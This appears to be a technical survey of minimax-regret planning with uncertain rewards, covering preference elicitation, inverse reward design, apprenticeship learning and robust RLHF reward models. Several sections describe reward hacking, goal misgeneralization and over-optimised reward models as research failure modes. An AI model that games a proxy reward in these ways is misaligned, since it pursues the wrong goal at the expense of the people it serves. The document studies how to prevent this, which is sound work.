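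Dropping policies makes room for others. The planner looks for the reward at which the best policy on the list falls furthest short of the optimal value, then adds the optimal policy for that reward. Within the region where a given policy is the best on the list, the shortfall is that policy's regret, which is largest at a corner, so the planner needs to check only the corners of these regions. Unlike πWitness, this method gives a value for ε at every step.

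Regan and Boutilier tested this approach on a version of COACH, a system that helps people with dementia do everyday tasks such as washing their hands. COACH can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. It should help the person finish without interrupting more than necessary, and the right balance depends on 12 reward parameters that a caregiver would have to supply. The starting list had fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, few enough to compute minimax regret within a second. The planner then had ten seconds to revise the list before each answer arrived.

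With the revised list, the planner found an optimal policy after about 60 questions, or five per parameter. It needed about 12 to reduce the upper bound on its regret to 20% of the starting value. A planner that kept the original list needed almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and its bound stopped falling after about 40, at roughly 18%. Further answers could not lower the bound because it still included the error from policies missing from the list.

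### Questions about parts, bundles and actions

Asking about one state-action pair at a time is wasteful when the same quantity contributes to many rewards. In the data centre, the reward is the sum of each server's utility minus the cost of moving resources. Each server can have zero to three units of resource and face three levels of demand, so there are only 24 utilities for the two servers. One server's utility with two units at high demand is part of the reward for 60 state-action pairs, because the other server can have zero or one unit and any of three demand levels, and the system can take any of ten actions. A single answer about that utility would therefore narrow the possible range of all 60 rewards.

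Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, develop ways to choose questions about rewards that are sums of several terms, along with exact and approximate algorithms for computing robust policies. They test these methods on server allocation and assistive technology.

Users can also compare whole sequences of states and actions, but these may contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Regan and Boutilier suggest summarising each sequence by counting the events that affect the reward, for example "three prompts and one call to the caregiver".

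In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), Weng and Zanuttini build a planning method around questions of this type. The method is given the ranking of the possible rewards but not their numerical values. It uses value iteration, the standard method that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its successors. Because it can't calculate a numerical value, it represents the value of each course of action as a bundle that records how many of each reward to expect.

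Suppose the robot's user ranks driving below cleaning the hall, and cleaning the hall below cleaning the kitchen. Looking two steps ahead and ignoring discounting, the planner has to compare two steps of hall cleaning with one drive and one step of kitchen cleaning. The ranking doesn't determine which is better, so the planner asks the user. Each answer gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Before asking about bundles v and v′, the planner solves a linear program to find the smallest value of r·v − r·v′ consistent with the earlier answers. If this value is not negative, v is at least as good as v′ and the question is unnecessary.

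*Interactive value iteration* can still ask many unnecessary questions. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* proposes three changes. The planner collects the bundles for all actions before asking anything, because if one action beats two others, the user need not compare those two. It then asks first about the comparisons that are likely to reveal the most. Finally, in the early rounds, it treats a bundle as worse if it could be better only by a small margin, and it gradually reduces that margin towards zero.

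The following averages are for 20 runs on a data-centre problem with 90 states and on COACH, adding one change at a time:

| Version | Questions, data centre | Questions, COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.7 | 169.9 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Most informative questions first | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| Small early errors allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with Regan and Boutilier's, although the problems are similar. Interactive value iteration starts with a complete ranking of the rewards and asks about bundles rather than single rewards. It also doesn't compute how much the planner could lose by stopping early, while the regret-based loop can stop after any answer with a known maximum regret.

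The paper argues that people find it easier to compare bundles than to answer bound queries, but its experiments used only simulated users. Discounting and chance events also produce bundles with fractional amounts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's user would have to compare 1.9 steps of hall cleaning with one drive plus 0.9 steps of kitchen cleaning.

Users may find it more natural to say which action they would take. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, let a simulated user name the best action in a state. The rewards consistent with such advice may not form a polytope, but the planner can still use the integer program that finds the witness reward. If the user says that action a is best in state s, the planner fixes z(s, a) = 1, which restricts the adversary to rewards for which a is optimal in s.

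In the random problems, about two-thirds of the 20 to 50 states had unknown rewards, and a simulated user gave ten pieces of information one at a time. The user chose which state to give advice about using either the halve-largest-gap or the current-solution rule. Bound queries effectively reduced maximum regret, while advice about actions reduced true regret faster. Advice directly shows what to do under the actual reward but may leave many other rewards possible.

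Benavent and Zanuttini report that maximum regret was higher with advice than without it. This cannot happen if the planner minimises the same regret before and after receiving advice, since advice only shrinks R. The higher maximum regret may therefore reflect how they computed or measured the policies. The finding about true regret does not have this problem, though ten questions are too few to show which method would do better in the long run.

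They also compared advice given step by step with a single round in which the user saw the planner's first policy and named the best action wherever it went wrong. On the random problems, fewer than ten pieces of step-by-step advice led to better policies than an average of 17 given at once. The later advice was more useful because the user gave it after seeing a policy that already took the earlier advice into account.

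The selection rules did badly on a diamond-shaped problem, where many equally short routes lead to the goal and each passes through one state with an unknown reward. Benavent and Zanuttini attribute this to the difficulty of finding useful advice with these rules away from the route the planner currently prefers. The explanation fits current-solution, which favours states that the current policy or its rival visits, but it fits halve-largest-gap less well because that rule ignores routes.

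The planner did very well in a single round on the same problem if the user also named the outcome the action was meant to achieve. For example, a driver might say "take the other road, to see the canyon" instead of just "take the other road". A navigation system given only the action might return to the shorter road as soon as possible, but one also given the purpose would stay on the scenic road until the canyon.

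### Choosing questions by information gain

A planner with a prior over the rewards could choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the rewards, usually measured in bits. A yes-or-no question provides at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum when both answers are equally likely and the answer is certain to be truthful.

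Information about the rewards is not always useful for planning. If the planner treats the rewards as independent and all values in each interval as equally likely, every midpoint question gains exactly one bit. Questions about the three rewards with gaps of 10, 4 and 6 then have the same information gain, although the policy never collects the reward with the gap of 10. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, halve-largest-gap removed far more uncertainty about the rewards than current-solution but was slower to find a good policy.

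The tests of interactive value iteration only appear to contradict this. One way of ordering the questions draws 5,000 sample rewards from those still possible and favours the question that divides them most evenly, which is close to maximising information gain under a uniform prior. Another favours the question whose answer would settle the most other comparisons. Both were similarly effective, with the sampling method slightly ahead. However, interactive value iteration considers only comparisons between actions it can't yet rank, which excludes most of the irrelevant questions before it chooses the most informative one.

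A planner with a prior could also measure information about the best policy instead of the rewards, or estimate how much an answer would raise the expected value of its policy. Regan and Boutilier note that Delage and Mannor used sampling to estimate this increase. Like current-solution, both methods account for how the planner will use an answer, but their choice of question depends on the prior.

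### Wrong and inconsistent answers

The regret loop assumes every answer is correct. A mistaken answer can remove the actual reward from R, and no later answer can restore it. Suppose the robot's user wrongly says that h is below 2.5. The planner then computes a maximum regret of zero for moving the robot to the kitchen, and moves it there. If h is at most 3.5, the mistake does no harm, because moving is optimal anyway. But if h is 5 and k is 4, the robot loses 15, and the computed regret of zero gives no reason to ask another question.

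One remedy is to allow for a margin of error in each answer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, do this for comparisons between possible results of a heart-allocation policy. They take a person's preference for outcome x over outcome y to mean only that x is at most δ worse than y. As long as every mistake stays within that margin, the person's actual preferences are not ruled out.

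If answers to bound queries may be wrong when the reward is within δ of b, a yes to "Is the reward at least b?" shows only that r(s, a) ≥ b − δ. A midpoint query then shrinks an interval of length L to L/2 + δ instead of L/2, so repeated queries bring the length towards 2δ but not below it. Some maximum regret may therefore remain however many questions the planner asks.

How much can remain follows from a general bound. Suppose that every reward has its own interval of length at most w, and let f_c be an optimal policy for the midpoints c. Under a feasible reward r, a rival g has an advantage of

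r·g − r·f_c = c·(g − f_c) + (r − c)·(g − f_c).

The first term is at most zero because f_c is optimal for c. In the second term, each reward differs from its midpoint by at most w/2, and the frequencies of each policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the term is at most w/(1 − γ). Once the intervals are close to 2δ long, minimax regret is at most about 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 20δ for γ = 0.9. A planner should set τ with this limit in mind, or it may never be able to stop asking questions.

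The margin has to be large enough to cover people's mistakes, and their answers can be quite inconsistent. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare pairs of outcomes that differed on six objectives, such as survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart has to travel. Their method, which does not select questions by regret, needed an average of 39.8 comparisons per person to estimate how much weight that person gave each objective. They then asked ten more questions, chosen at random. The estimated weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 91.2% when the researchers allowed a margin of 0.1 in the difference in value.

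Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the estimated weights, or from preferences that no weighted sum can describe. Either way, a planner that removed reward hypotheses after each of these answers could easily remove the correct one. The study also suggests that 100 or 200 questions may be too many for a volunteer. People who did not finish left after 8.3 questions on average, and the study excluded them.

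Bayesian methods can handle mistaken answers more naturally, because an answer that is unlikely under a reward hypothesis makes that hypothesis less probable without eliminating it. Zilberstein and colleagues object that these methods depend on the chosen prior and error model for their performance, can require a lot of computation, and generally provide no worst-case guarantee. Regan and Boutilier propose extending the regret approach with looser constraints or an analysis of how sensitive the regret is to each answer, but they leave this to future work.

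### Bounds on the number of questions and new sets of policies

Zilberstein and colleagues make two objections to elicitation guided by minimax regret. First, the method does not predict how many questions the planner will need to reach a given regret, although it bounds the regret after each answer. Second, regret that is low for one set of available policies may not stay low when the set changes.

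Planners that use bound queries can partly meet the first objection. Suppose that 50 rewards each lie in their own interval of length 1 and that γ is 0.95. If the user answers truthfully, 250 questions are enough to halve every interval five times, which reduces each to length 1/32. By the bound above, minimax regret is then at most 20/32, or about 0.63. Halve-largest-gap follows this schedule, so it has a guarantee in advance, though a loose one. Regan and Boutilier's result for current-solution, fewer than 100 questions on average, is much better, but it was only observed on 20 random problems.

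No such schedule can guarantee a regret of exactly zero. In the flat, the two policies are equally good when 10h = 9k − 1. The closer the actual rewards are to this line, the more questions the planner may need to prove which policy is better, even though choosing the worse one loses less reward. A planner with a small positive τ avoids this problem.

The second objection is more serious for planners whose circumstances change. Suppose the user says truthfully that h is below 2.5. Moving to the kitchen is then optimal for every remaining reward, and the planner stops with a maximum regret of zero. Later, a staircase is built between the rooms, and the reward for each drive falls from −1 to −20. Staying in the hall now earns between 0 and 25, and moving earns between 16 and 34. The minimax regret is now about 7.1.

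The user's answers about cleaning are still valid, so the planner can keep R and resume asking questions. But it may have to ask about rewards it could previously ignore. Much of the 67.8% of interval length that current-solution left unexplored in the random problems could become relevant if the transitions or available actions changed.

The available policies for heart transplants change with donor supply, the patients and medical practice. Zilberstein and colleagues also want to combine many people's preferences, so they try to learn each person's actual weights. If they know the weights to within a small error, they can evaluate any future policy.

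They show that minimax regret can serve this purpose too, if the planner measures it over a suitable set of hypothetical outcomes. Scale each person's list of weights u to length 1, and let the possible outcomes be all lists of non-negative numbers of length 1. The best outcome for u is then u itself, with a value of u·u = 1. If the planner instead chooses its estimate û, its regret is

1 − û·u = ½‖û − u‖²,

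half the squared distance between the estimated and actual weights. Reducing the maximum regret to ε²/2 therefore guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the actual weights.

In simulations with six weights and 20 random users, Zilberstein and colleagues' own method reached the required accuracy with fewer questions than minimax regret. It begins by cutting the set of possible weights through a central point, then switches to a slower procedure with a known limit on the expected number of questions. Minimax regret's main advantage is that it can ignore rewards that don't affect the current choice. The comparison didn't test this because it required learning every weight equally well.

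Learning all the weights also requires a minimum number of comparisons. Each comparison has three possible answers ("the first", "the second" and "too close to call"), so Q comparisons can divide the possible weights into at most 3^Q groups. The number of groups needed to learn d weights to an accuracy of ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d−1). Q must therefore grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), even if some of the weights never affect a decision.

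## Reward hypotheses inferred from designed rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

When no user can answer questions about rewards, the only evidence about the actual reward may be a reward function written for an earlier task, recordings of a person at work, or old comparisons. This evidence rarely gives firm bounds. Researchers often turn it into a probability distribution over rewards, and minimising maximum regret then requires choosing which of those rewards to include in the feasible reward set R.

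### A designed reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted rather than as a definition of it. In their running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through it.

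The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote and w a hypothesis about the weights she intended. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, which gives the posterior

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ contains the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

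Suppose Alice can write only two rewards, one that keeps the robot on a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. If she dislikes driving on grass, the dirt route is worth 10 to her and the grass route 8. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is worth 9 and the shorter grass route 10. With β = 1, she writes the dirt reward with probability 0.88 if she dislikes grass and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the robot initially considered these two preferences equally likely, receiving the dirt reward would raise the probability it assigns to her disliking grass from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

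The robot learns nothing about lava because the training environment contains none. The lava weight has no effect on φ̃ or on the behaviour that any other reward would have produced, so it cancels out of the formula. Its posterior is then the same as its prior, provided the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. The robot can therefore tell which parts of the written reward Alice tested.

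Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each alternative reward requires solving another planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of alternatives or replace Z(w) with a sum over possible trajectories. The second approximation treats Alice as if she had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that her reward produces in training.

### The reference point and what regret would change

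The planner in *Inverse Reward Design* samples reward weights from the posterior and chooses the trajectory whose worst return across the samples is highest. This maximin rule requires the sampled rewards to share a common zero, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary. They therefore subtract the return of a reference behaviour under each hypothesis before taking the worst case.

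The choice of reference can decide the route. Suppose a detour along dirt is worth 6, and a direct route is worth 8 plus the weight of one patch of unfamiliar terrain, which could be anything from −10 (lava) to 10 (gold). Subtracting four different references gives:

| Reference | Direct route, lava | Direct route, gold | Detour, lava | Detour, gold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the start (worth 0) | −2 | 18 | 6 | 6 | Detour |
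| The detour | −8 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Detour |
| The direct route | 0 | 0 | 8 | −12 | Direct |
| The best route for each hypothesis | −8 | 0 | 0 | −12 | Direct |

The last row shows minimax regret. The reference is no longer arbitrary, but the robot drives onto terrain that could be lava, because its regret would be 12 if it missed the gold and only 8 if it hit the lava. If it is allowed to randomise, it takes the direct route with probability 0.6, which lowers the maximum regret to 4.8.

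Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation that their planner avoids a pot of gold as readily as lava. Minimising regret removes that bias, but also the automatic caution that made the method attractive. If the unknown weight lies between −a and b, a deterministic regret planner takes the detour only if a exceeds b + 4. A designer who believes that surprises are more often disasters than windfalls has to build that belief into R. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method so that the robot can also ask the designer questions.

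Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references: the starting state, the average feature totals from training, and the quantity

log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)),

summed (strictly, integrated) over all trajectories ξ. This last one is close to minimax regret. With N possible trajectories, it lies between the best return under w and the best return plus log N, so a planner that uses it chooses a trajectory whose maximum regret is at most log N above the smallest possible. With four moves available at each step, however, log N grows by about 1.4 per step, so the approximation is good only if the rewards are large.

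In their preliminary comparison, the training reference worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually allowed a trajectory like those from training. The choice of measure also matters, because their main experiment measured how often the robot entered lava. A planner that accepts some risk of lava for a chance of gold would do badly on that measure, regardless of its regret.

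On test maps with 5% lava, robots that used the posterior entered lava less often than robots that followed Alice's reward literally. The method also handled a case of reward hacking, in which two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting readings on a new kind of cell. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The method still worked when the robot had only 50-dimensional observations instead of terrain labels. It did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that was trained without examples of lava and could misclassify lava as the target.

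Later methods use the posterior differently. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer wrote separately for several environments, then plans for the average reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the risk-averse planner and lists comparison with baseline features as one way to compute its policy.

### Three benchmarks for measuring loss

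All these planners solve the same kind of problem, which is to choose f to

maximise the smallest value, over r ∈ R, of r·f − b(r),

where b(r) is the benchmark return under r. For minimax regret, b(r) is V*(r), the return of the best policy for that reward. It can also be the return of a demonstrator, or that of a fixed baseline. In the warehouse, the three can lead to three different choices:

| Benchmark | Benchmark return under r₁ (speed) | Benchmark return under r₂ (care) | Worst margin of A | Worst margin of B | Worst margin of C | Choice |
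|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for each reward | 10 | 4 | −3 | −10 | −6.5 | A |
| A demonstrator who uses B | 0 | 4 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | B |
| A fixed return of zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | C |

The demonstrator's return r·f_E is linear in r, so a planner that uses it as the benchmark can solve a single linear program, as for maximin. The resulting guarantee is weaker than a bound on regret, because a policy's regret is its shortfall against the demonstrator plus the demonstrator's own regret. A policy that matches a poor demonstrator can therefore still have high regret.

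Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use the demonstrator as the benchmark. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The planner picks a policy to maximise its smallest gain over the demonstrator, and an adversary picks the weights to minimise that gain. The maximum is never negative, because the planner could copy the demonstrator, and it is positive if some policy does better than the demonstrator on every feature.

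If the warehouse demonstrator tosses a coin to choose between A and B, for example, the demonstration earns 5 under r₁ and 2.5 under r₂. Choosing A with probability 5/18 and C otherwise earns about 0.31 more under each reward, so it improves on the demonstration whichever of the two reflects what the users want.

In each round, Syed and Schapire's algorithm solves one ordinary MDP to find a policy for the current feature weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. At the end it mixes all the policies equally. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

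Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator against an earlier one that matches the demonstrator's feature totals. A fast but careless demonstrator had 1.1 collisions per second. The matching algorithm reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator, who deliberately hit cars and left the road, had 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Their algorithm drove faster and had neither. This was possible because the signs of the weights already marked collisions as bad. If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign and includes every feature with both signs, the guaranteed gain falls to zero and the algorithm just imitates the demonstrator.

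When there is no demonstrator, Syed and Schapire set the benchmark to zero, which makes the problem maximin. The resulting policy drove the car at medium speed without collisions.

### Averaging over the worst hypotheses

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, objected that a purely adversarial reward makes a robot too cautious, while planning for the average reward ignores risk. Their method, BROIL, chooses a policy to

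maximise λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ].

Here ψ is either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's, and λ lies between 0 and 1. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. With 2,000 equally weighted samples and α = 0.95, CVaR is the average over the worst 100. Unlike the percentile criterion, CVaR gives a linear program.

In a machine-replacement problem with four stages of wear, the cost of doing nothing was usually low but occasionally enormous. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ improved the worst cases considerably and reduced the average return only slightly.

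Another experiment used a grid of white and red cells, both of unknown cost. A single demonstration stayed on white cells and left part of the grid unexplored. With λ = 0, the version that considered only return took a short cut through one red cell, because white cells might also be costly and the short cut crossed fewer of them. The version that subtracted the demonstrator's return avoided red entirely. Because the demonstrator had visited only white cells, the subtraction cancelled some of the uncertainty about the cost of white but none of the uncertainty about red. Both versions did better than a risk-neutral method and a maximin method, but Brown and colleagues built these small problems to show the differences. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later adapted BROIL to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

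Brown and colleagues call their second version "baseline regret", but its benchmark is the demonstrator rather than the optimal policy. To use true regret, a planner could compute V*(rᵢ) for each sampled reward rᵢ and set ψ to r·f − V*(r). The program stays linear, though 2,000 samples would require solving 2,000 extra MDPs. With λ = 0 and α high enough that only the worst sample counts, the result is a minimax-regret policy for the samples.

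### Turning a posterior into a feasible set

The simplest way to build R from a posterior is to use a set of samples from it. A linear program then finds the minimax-regret policy, and the regret guarantee also covers every mixture of the samples.

But the policy then depends on how many samples the planner draws. With more samples, a hypothesis that is almost certainly false is more likely to determine the policy. Suppose the posterior in the warehouse gives r₁ a probability of 99.9% and r₂ a probability of 0.1%. The probability that r₂ appears at least once is about 10% in a hundred independent samples and about 86% in 2,000. If r₂ is missing, the planner chooses A, with an expected regret of 0.003. If r₂ appears even once, the planner mixes A and C, and its expected regret rises to 2.17.

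Too few samples cause the opposite problem. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the worst-case planner was substantially more reliable when it could choose a different sample for each step of a trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because each sample then needs to assign low reward to only one type of terrain, not all of them at once. A regret planner can't safely use this method, because an adversary that changes the reward at every step distorts regret.

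A credible region is less sensitive to the number of samples. A 95% region contains rewards with a total posterior probability of 95%. If the prior and the model of the designer are right, there is at least a 95% probability that the policy's true regret is no more than its maximum regret over the region. But many different regions contain 95% of the posterior probability, and each may give a different policy. The region may also leave out a 3% chance of lava, in which case the maximum regret does not reflect how bad the lava would be.

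If the region is a ball, the planner can enclose it in a box to get a separate interval for each weight. With 50 weights, the corners of the box are √50, or about seven, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Regret is largest at a corner, so the policy may depend on rewards to which the posterior assigns almost no probability.

CVaR avoids this all-or-nothing choice because it keeps the probabilities. With α = 0.95, the worst 5% of the warehouse posterior is mostly r₁, with a small share of r₂, so the CVaR of A's regret is only 0.003/0.05 = 0.06 and the planner still chooses A. However, the planner no longer has a guarantee that holds for every member of R, and its policy now depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

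### When the true reward lies outside the set

Suppose that the actual reward r* is not in R, but that some feasible reward r differs from it by at most ε for every state-action pair. Let f be a policy with maximum regret δ over R, and let g be any rival. Then

r*·g − r*·f = r·(g − f) + (r* − r)·(g − f).

The first term on the right is at most δ, because r is in R. The second is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because the error changes each policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). Hence

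true regret ≤ δ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The factor of 2 appears because the error can make the rival look worse and the chosen policy look better at the same time. A guaranteed minimum return falls by only ε/(1 − γ), since it involves just one policy. Syed and Schapire's guarantee relative to the demonstrator includes the same term, 2ε/(1 − γ), for rewards that their features can't represent exactly.

In the flat, the planner calculated a maximum regret of zero because the user wrongly said that h was below 2.5. If h is actually 5 and k is 4, the nearest feasible reward has an error of 2.5 for cleaning the hall and none elsewhere. The bound is then 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50, although the true regret is 15. The planner can tighten the bound by adding 1.25 to every feasible reward, which leaves all regrets unchanged. This reduces the largest error to 1.25 and the bound to 25.

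The bound is useful for small errors such as rounding, but nearly useless if the hypotheses lack a feature that matters. If the true reward penalises lava by 100 and no reward in R can penalise it, ε may be as large as 100, and the computed regret will not reveal this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar failure. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward on those values would come close to what Alice wanted, so drawing more samples from the same posterior would not help.

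### Regret in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error, often in problems too large for exact planning. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use minimax regret there to learn from demonstrations. Their set contains the rewards under which the best policy beats the demonstrator by at most a chosen tolerance η. In an MDP with known dynamics, this means

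r·g − r·f_E ≤ η for every policy g,

the usual constraints for an optimal demonstrator, with some slack. The demonstrator's own maximum regret over this set is at most η, so the minimax regret can't exceed η either. With a larger η, the set is more likely to contain a reward that fits the task, but the guarantee weakens. Zhou and Li suggest adjusting the tolerance according to how well the learned policy performs.

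Their method, PAGAR, trains a "protagonist" policy alongside an "antagonist" that approximates the best rival policy, while an adversary searches for the reward under which the antagonist most outperforms the protagonist. Zhou and Li report better results than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed. But a neural antagonist may fail to find the best rival, and PAGAR then underestimates regret, as the relaxed integer program does.

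*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret differently. The reward is known, and an adversary picks the training environments, called levels. The paper addresses goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

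They call a level distinguishing if pursuing such a proxy goal (the corner) can lose more than C of the true reward, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the proxy leads to optimal behaviour in the rest. Training is imperfect, so it finds some policy within ε of the best.

- If α ≤ ε, a policy that maximises average return to within ε can be optimal for the proxy and fall more than βC short of the best return in deployment.
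- A policy that minimises maximum regret to within ε falls at most ε short of the best return, whatever the mix of levels in deployment.

The first result holds because a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 per level in a fraction α of training levels and nothing in the rest. The second assumes that the policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them and the minimax regret is zero. In an imprecise-reward MDP, the planner can't observe which reward hypothesis is true and usually faces a positive minimax regret, so the second result doesn't carry over.

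Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and levels with many keys and few chests showed whether it valued keys for their own sake. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower values.

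The most robust method edited levels and used the best possible return in each. It learned the right goal at every positive α tested. The best possible return is rarely known, however, and estimating it by the highest return seen so far in a level worked poorly in the key world. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse there than random training, because the mouse seldom achieved a high return by chance and the adversary's estimates of its regret were therefore too low. At α = 0, regret-based training helped only if the edits could create distinguishing levels.

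They also show that maximising the worst-case return can produce the wrong goal if some levels offer little reward to any policy. They assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that matter, but acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in those levels. They leave the case where the reward is uncertain there to future work.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. If training goes too far, the predicted reward keeps rising while the actual quality falls. Comparisons between responses to a prompt can't determine the zero point of that prompt's rewards, and this zero point affects worst-case return but not regret.

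Little recent work on uncertain rewards in language-model training minimises worst-case regret. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several existing methods from one formula, but these methods are pessimistic about value, using the average reward, the lowest reward, or the average minus a penalty for uncertainty. *Projection Optimization* (2025), which covers training for several groups of users, connects its method to maximising the lowest value. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret to measure how far a response falls short of an optimal policy, not to guard against a set of possible rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes minimax regret as future work, to handle uncertainty about how strongly the proxy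 correlates with the true reward.

A method that does minimise worst-case regret comes from Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each prompt, their feasible set contains all rewards whose total difference from the learned rewards, added up over the possible responses, is at most a budget d. If the model gives response i with probability πᵢ and its learned reward is r̂ᵢ, the maximum regret is

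d + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − d πᵢ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ.

The adversary spends its whole budget on one response, one with a high learned reward that the model gives too rarely.

Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.6, and the budget d is 1. Always giving the higher-scoring response has a maximum regret of 0.6, because the other response's true reward might be 1.6. Giving the higher-scoring response with probability 0.7 reduces the maximum regret to 0.42, whichever response's reward the adversary raises. A maximin planner with the same budget chooses each response half the time, regardless of which has the higher learned reward. If d is 0.4 or less, the regret planner always gives the higher-scoring response. As d grows beyond 0.4, it moves towards choosing the two with equal probability.

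Regret is easy to compute here because each prompt is a one-step problem and the feasible set has only two vertices per response. Treating the prompts separately is exact only if the model can adjust its answer to each prompt independently, which a real language model can't do. Wang and colleagues' practical algorithm also has to estimate the maximum from a few sampled responses and adds the result to the reward as a bonus.

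They measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model that the language model did not train on. The best version of their method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. Worst-case value optimisation (maximin) reached only 0.79. These results favour regret over maximin on one benchmark, but the scores come from another reward model. They are also peak scores, and a developer without access to the gold model would not know when to stop training to reach them. The set of rewards is a ball around one learned reward, so it reflects how much the developer distrusts the reward model overall, not which rewards are consistent with the comparisons people made.
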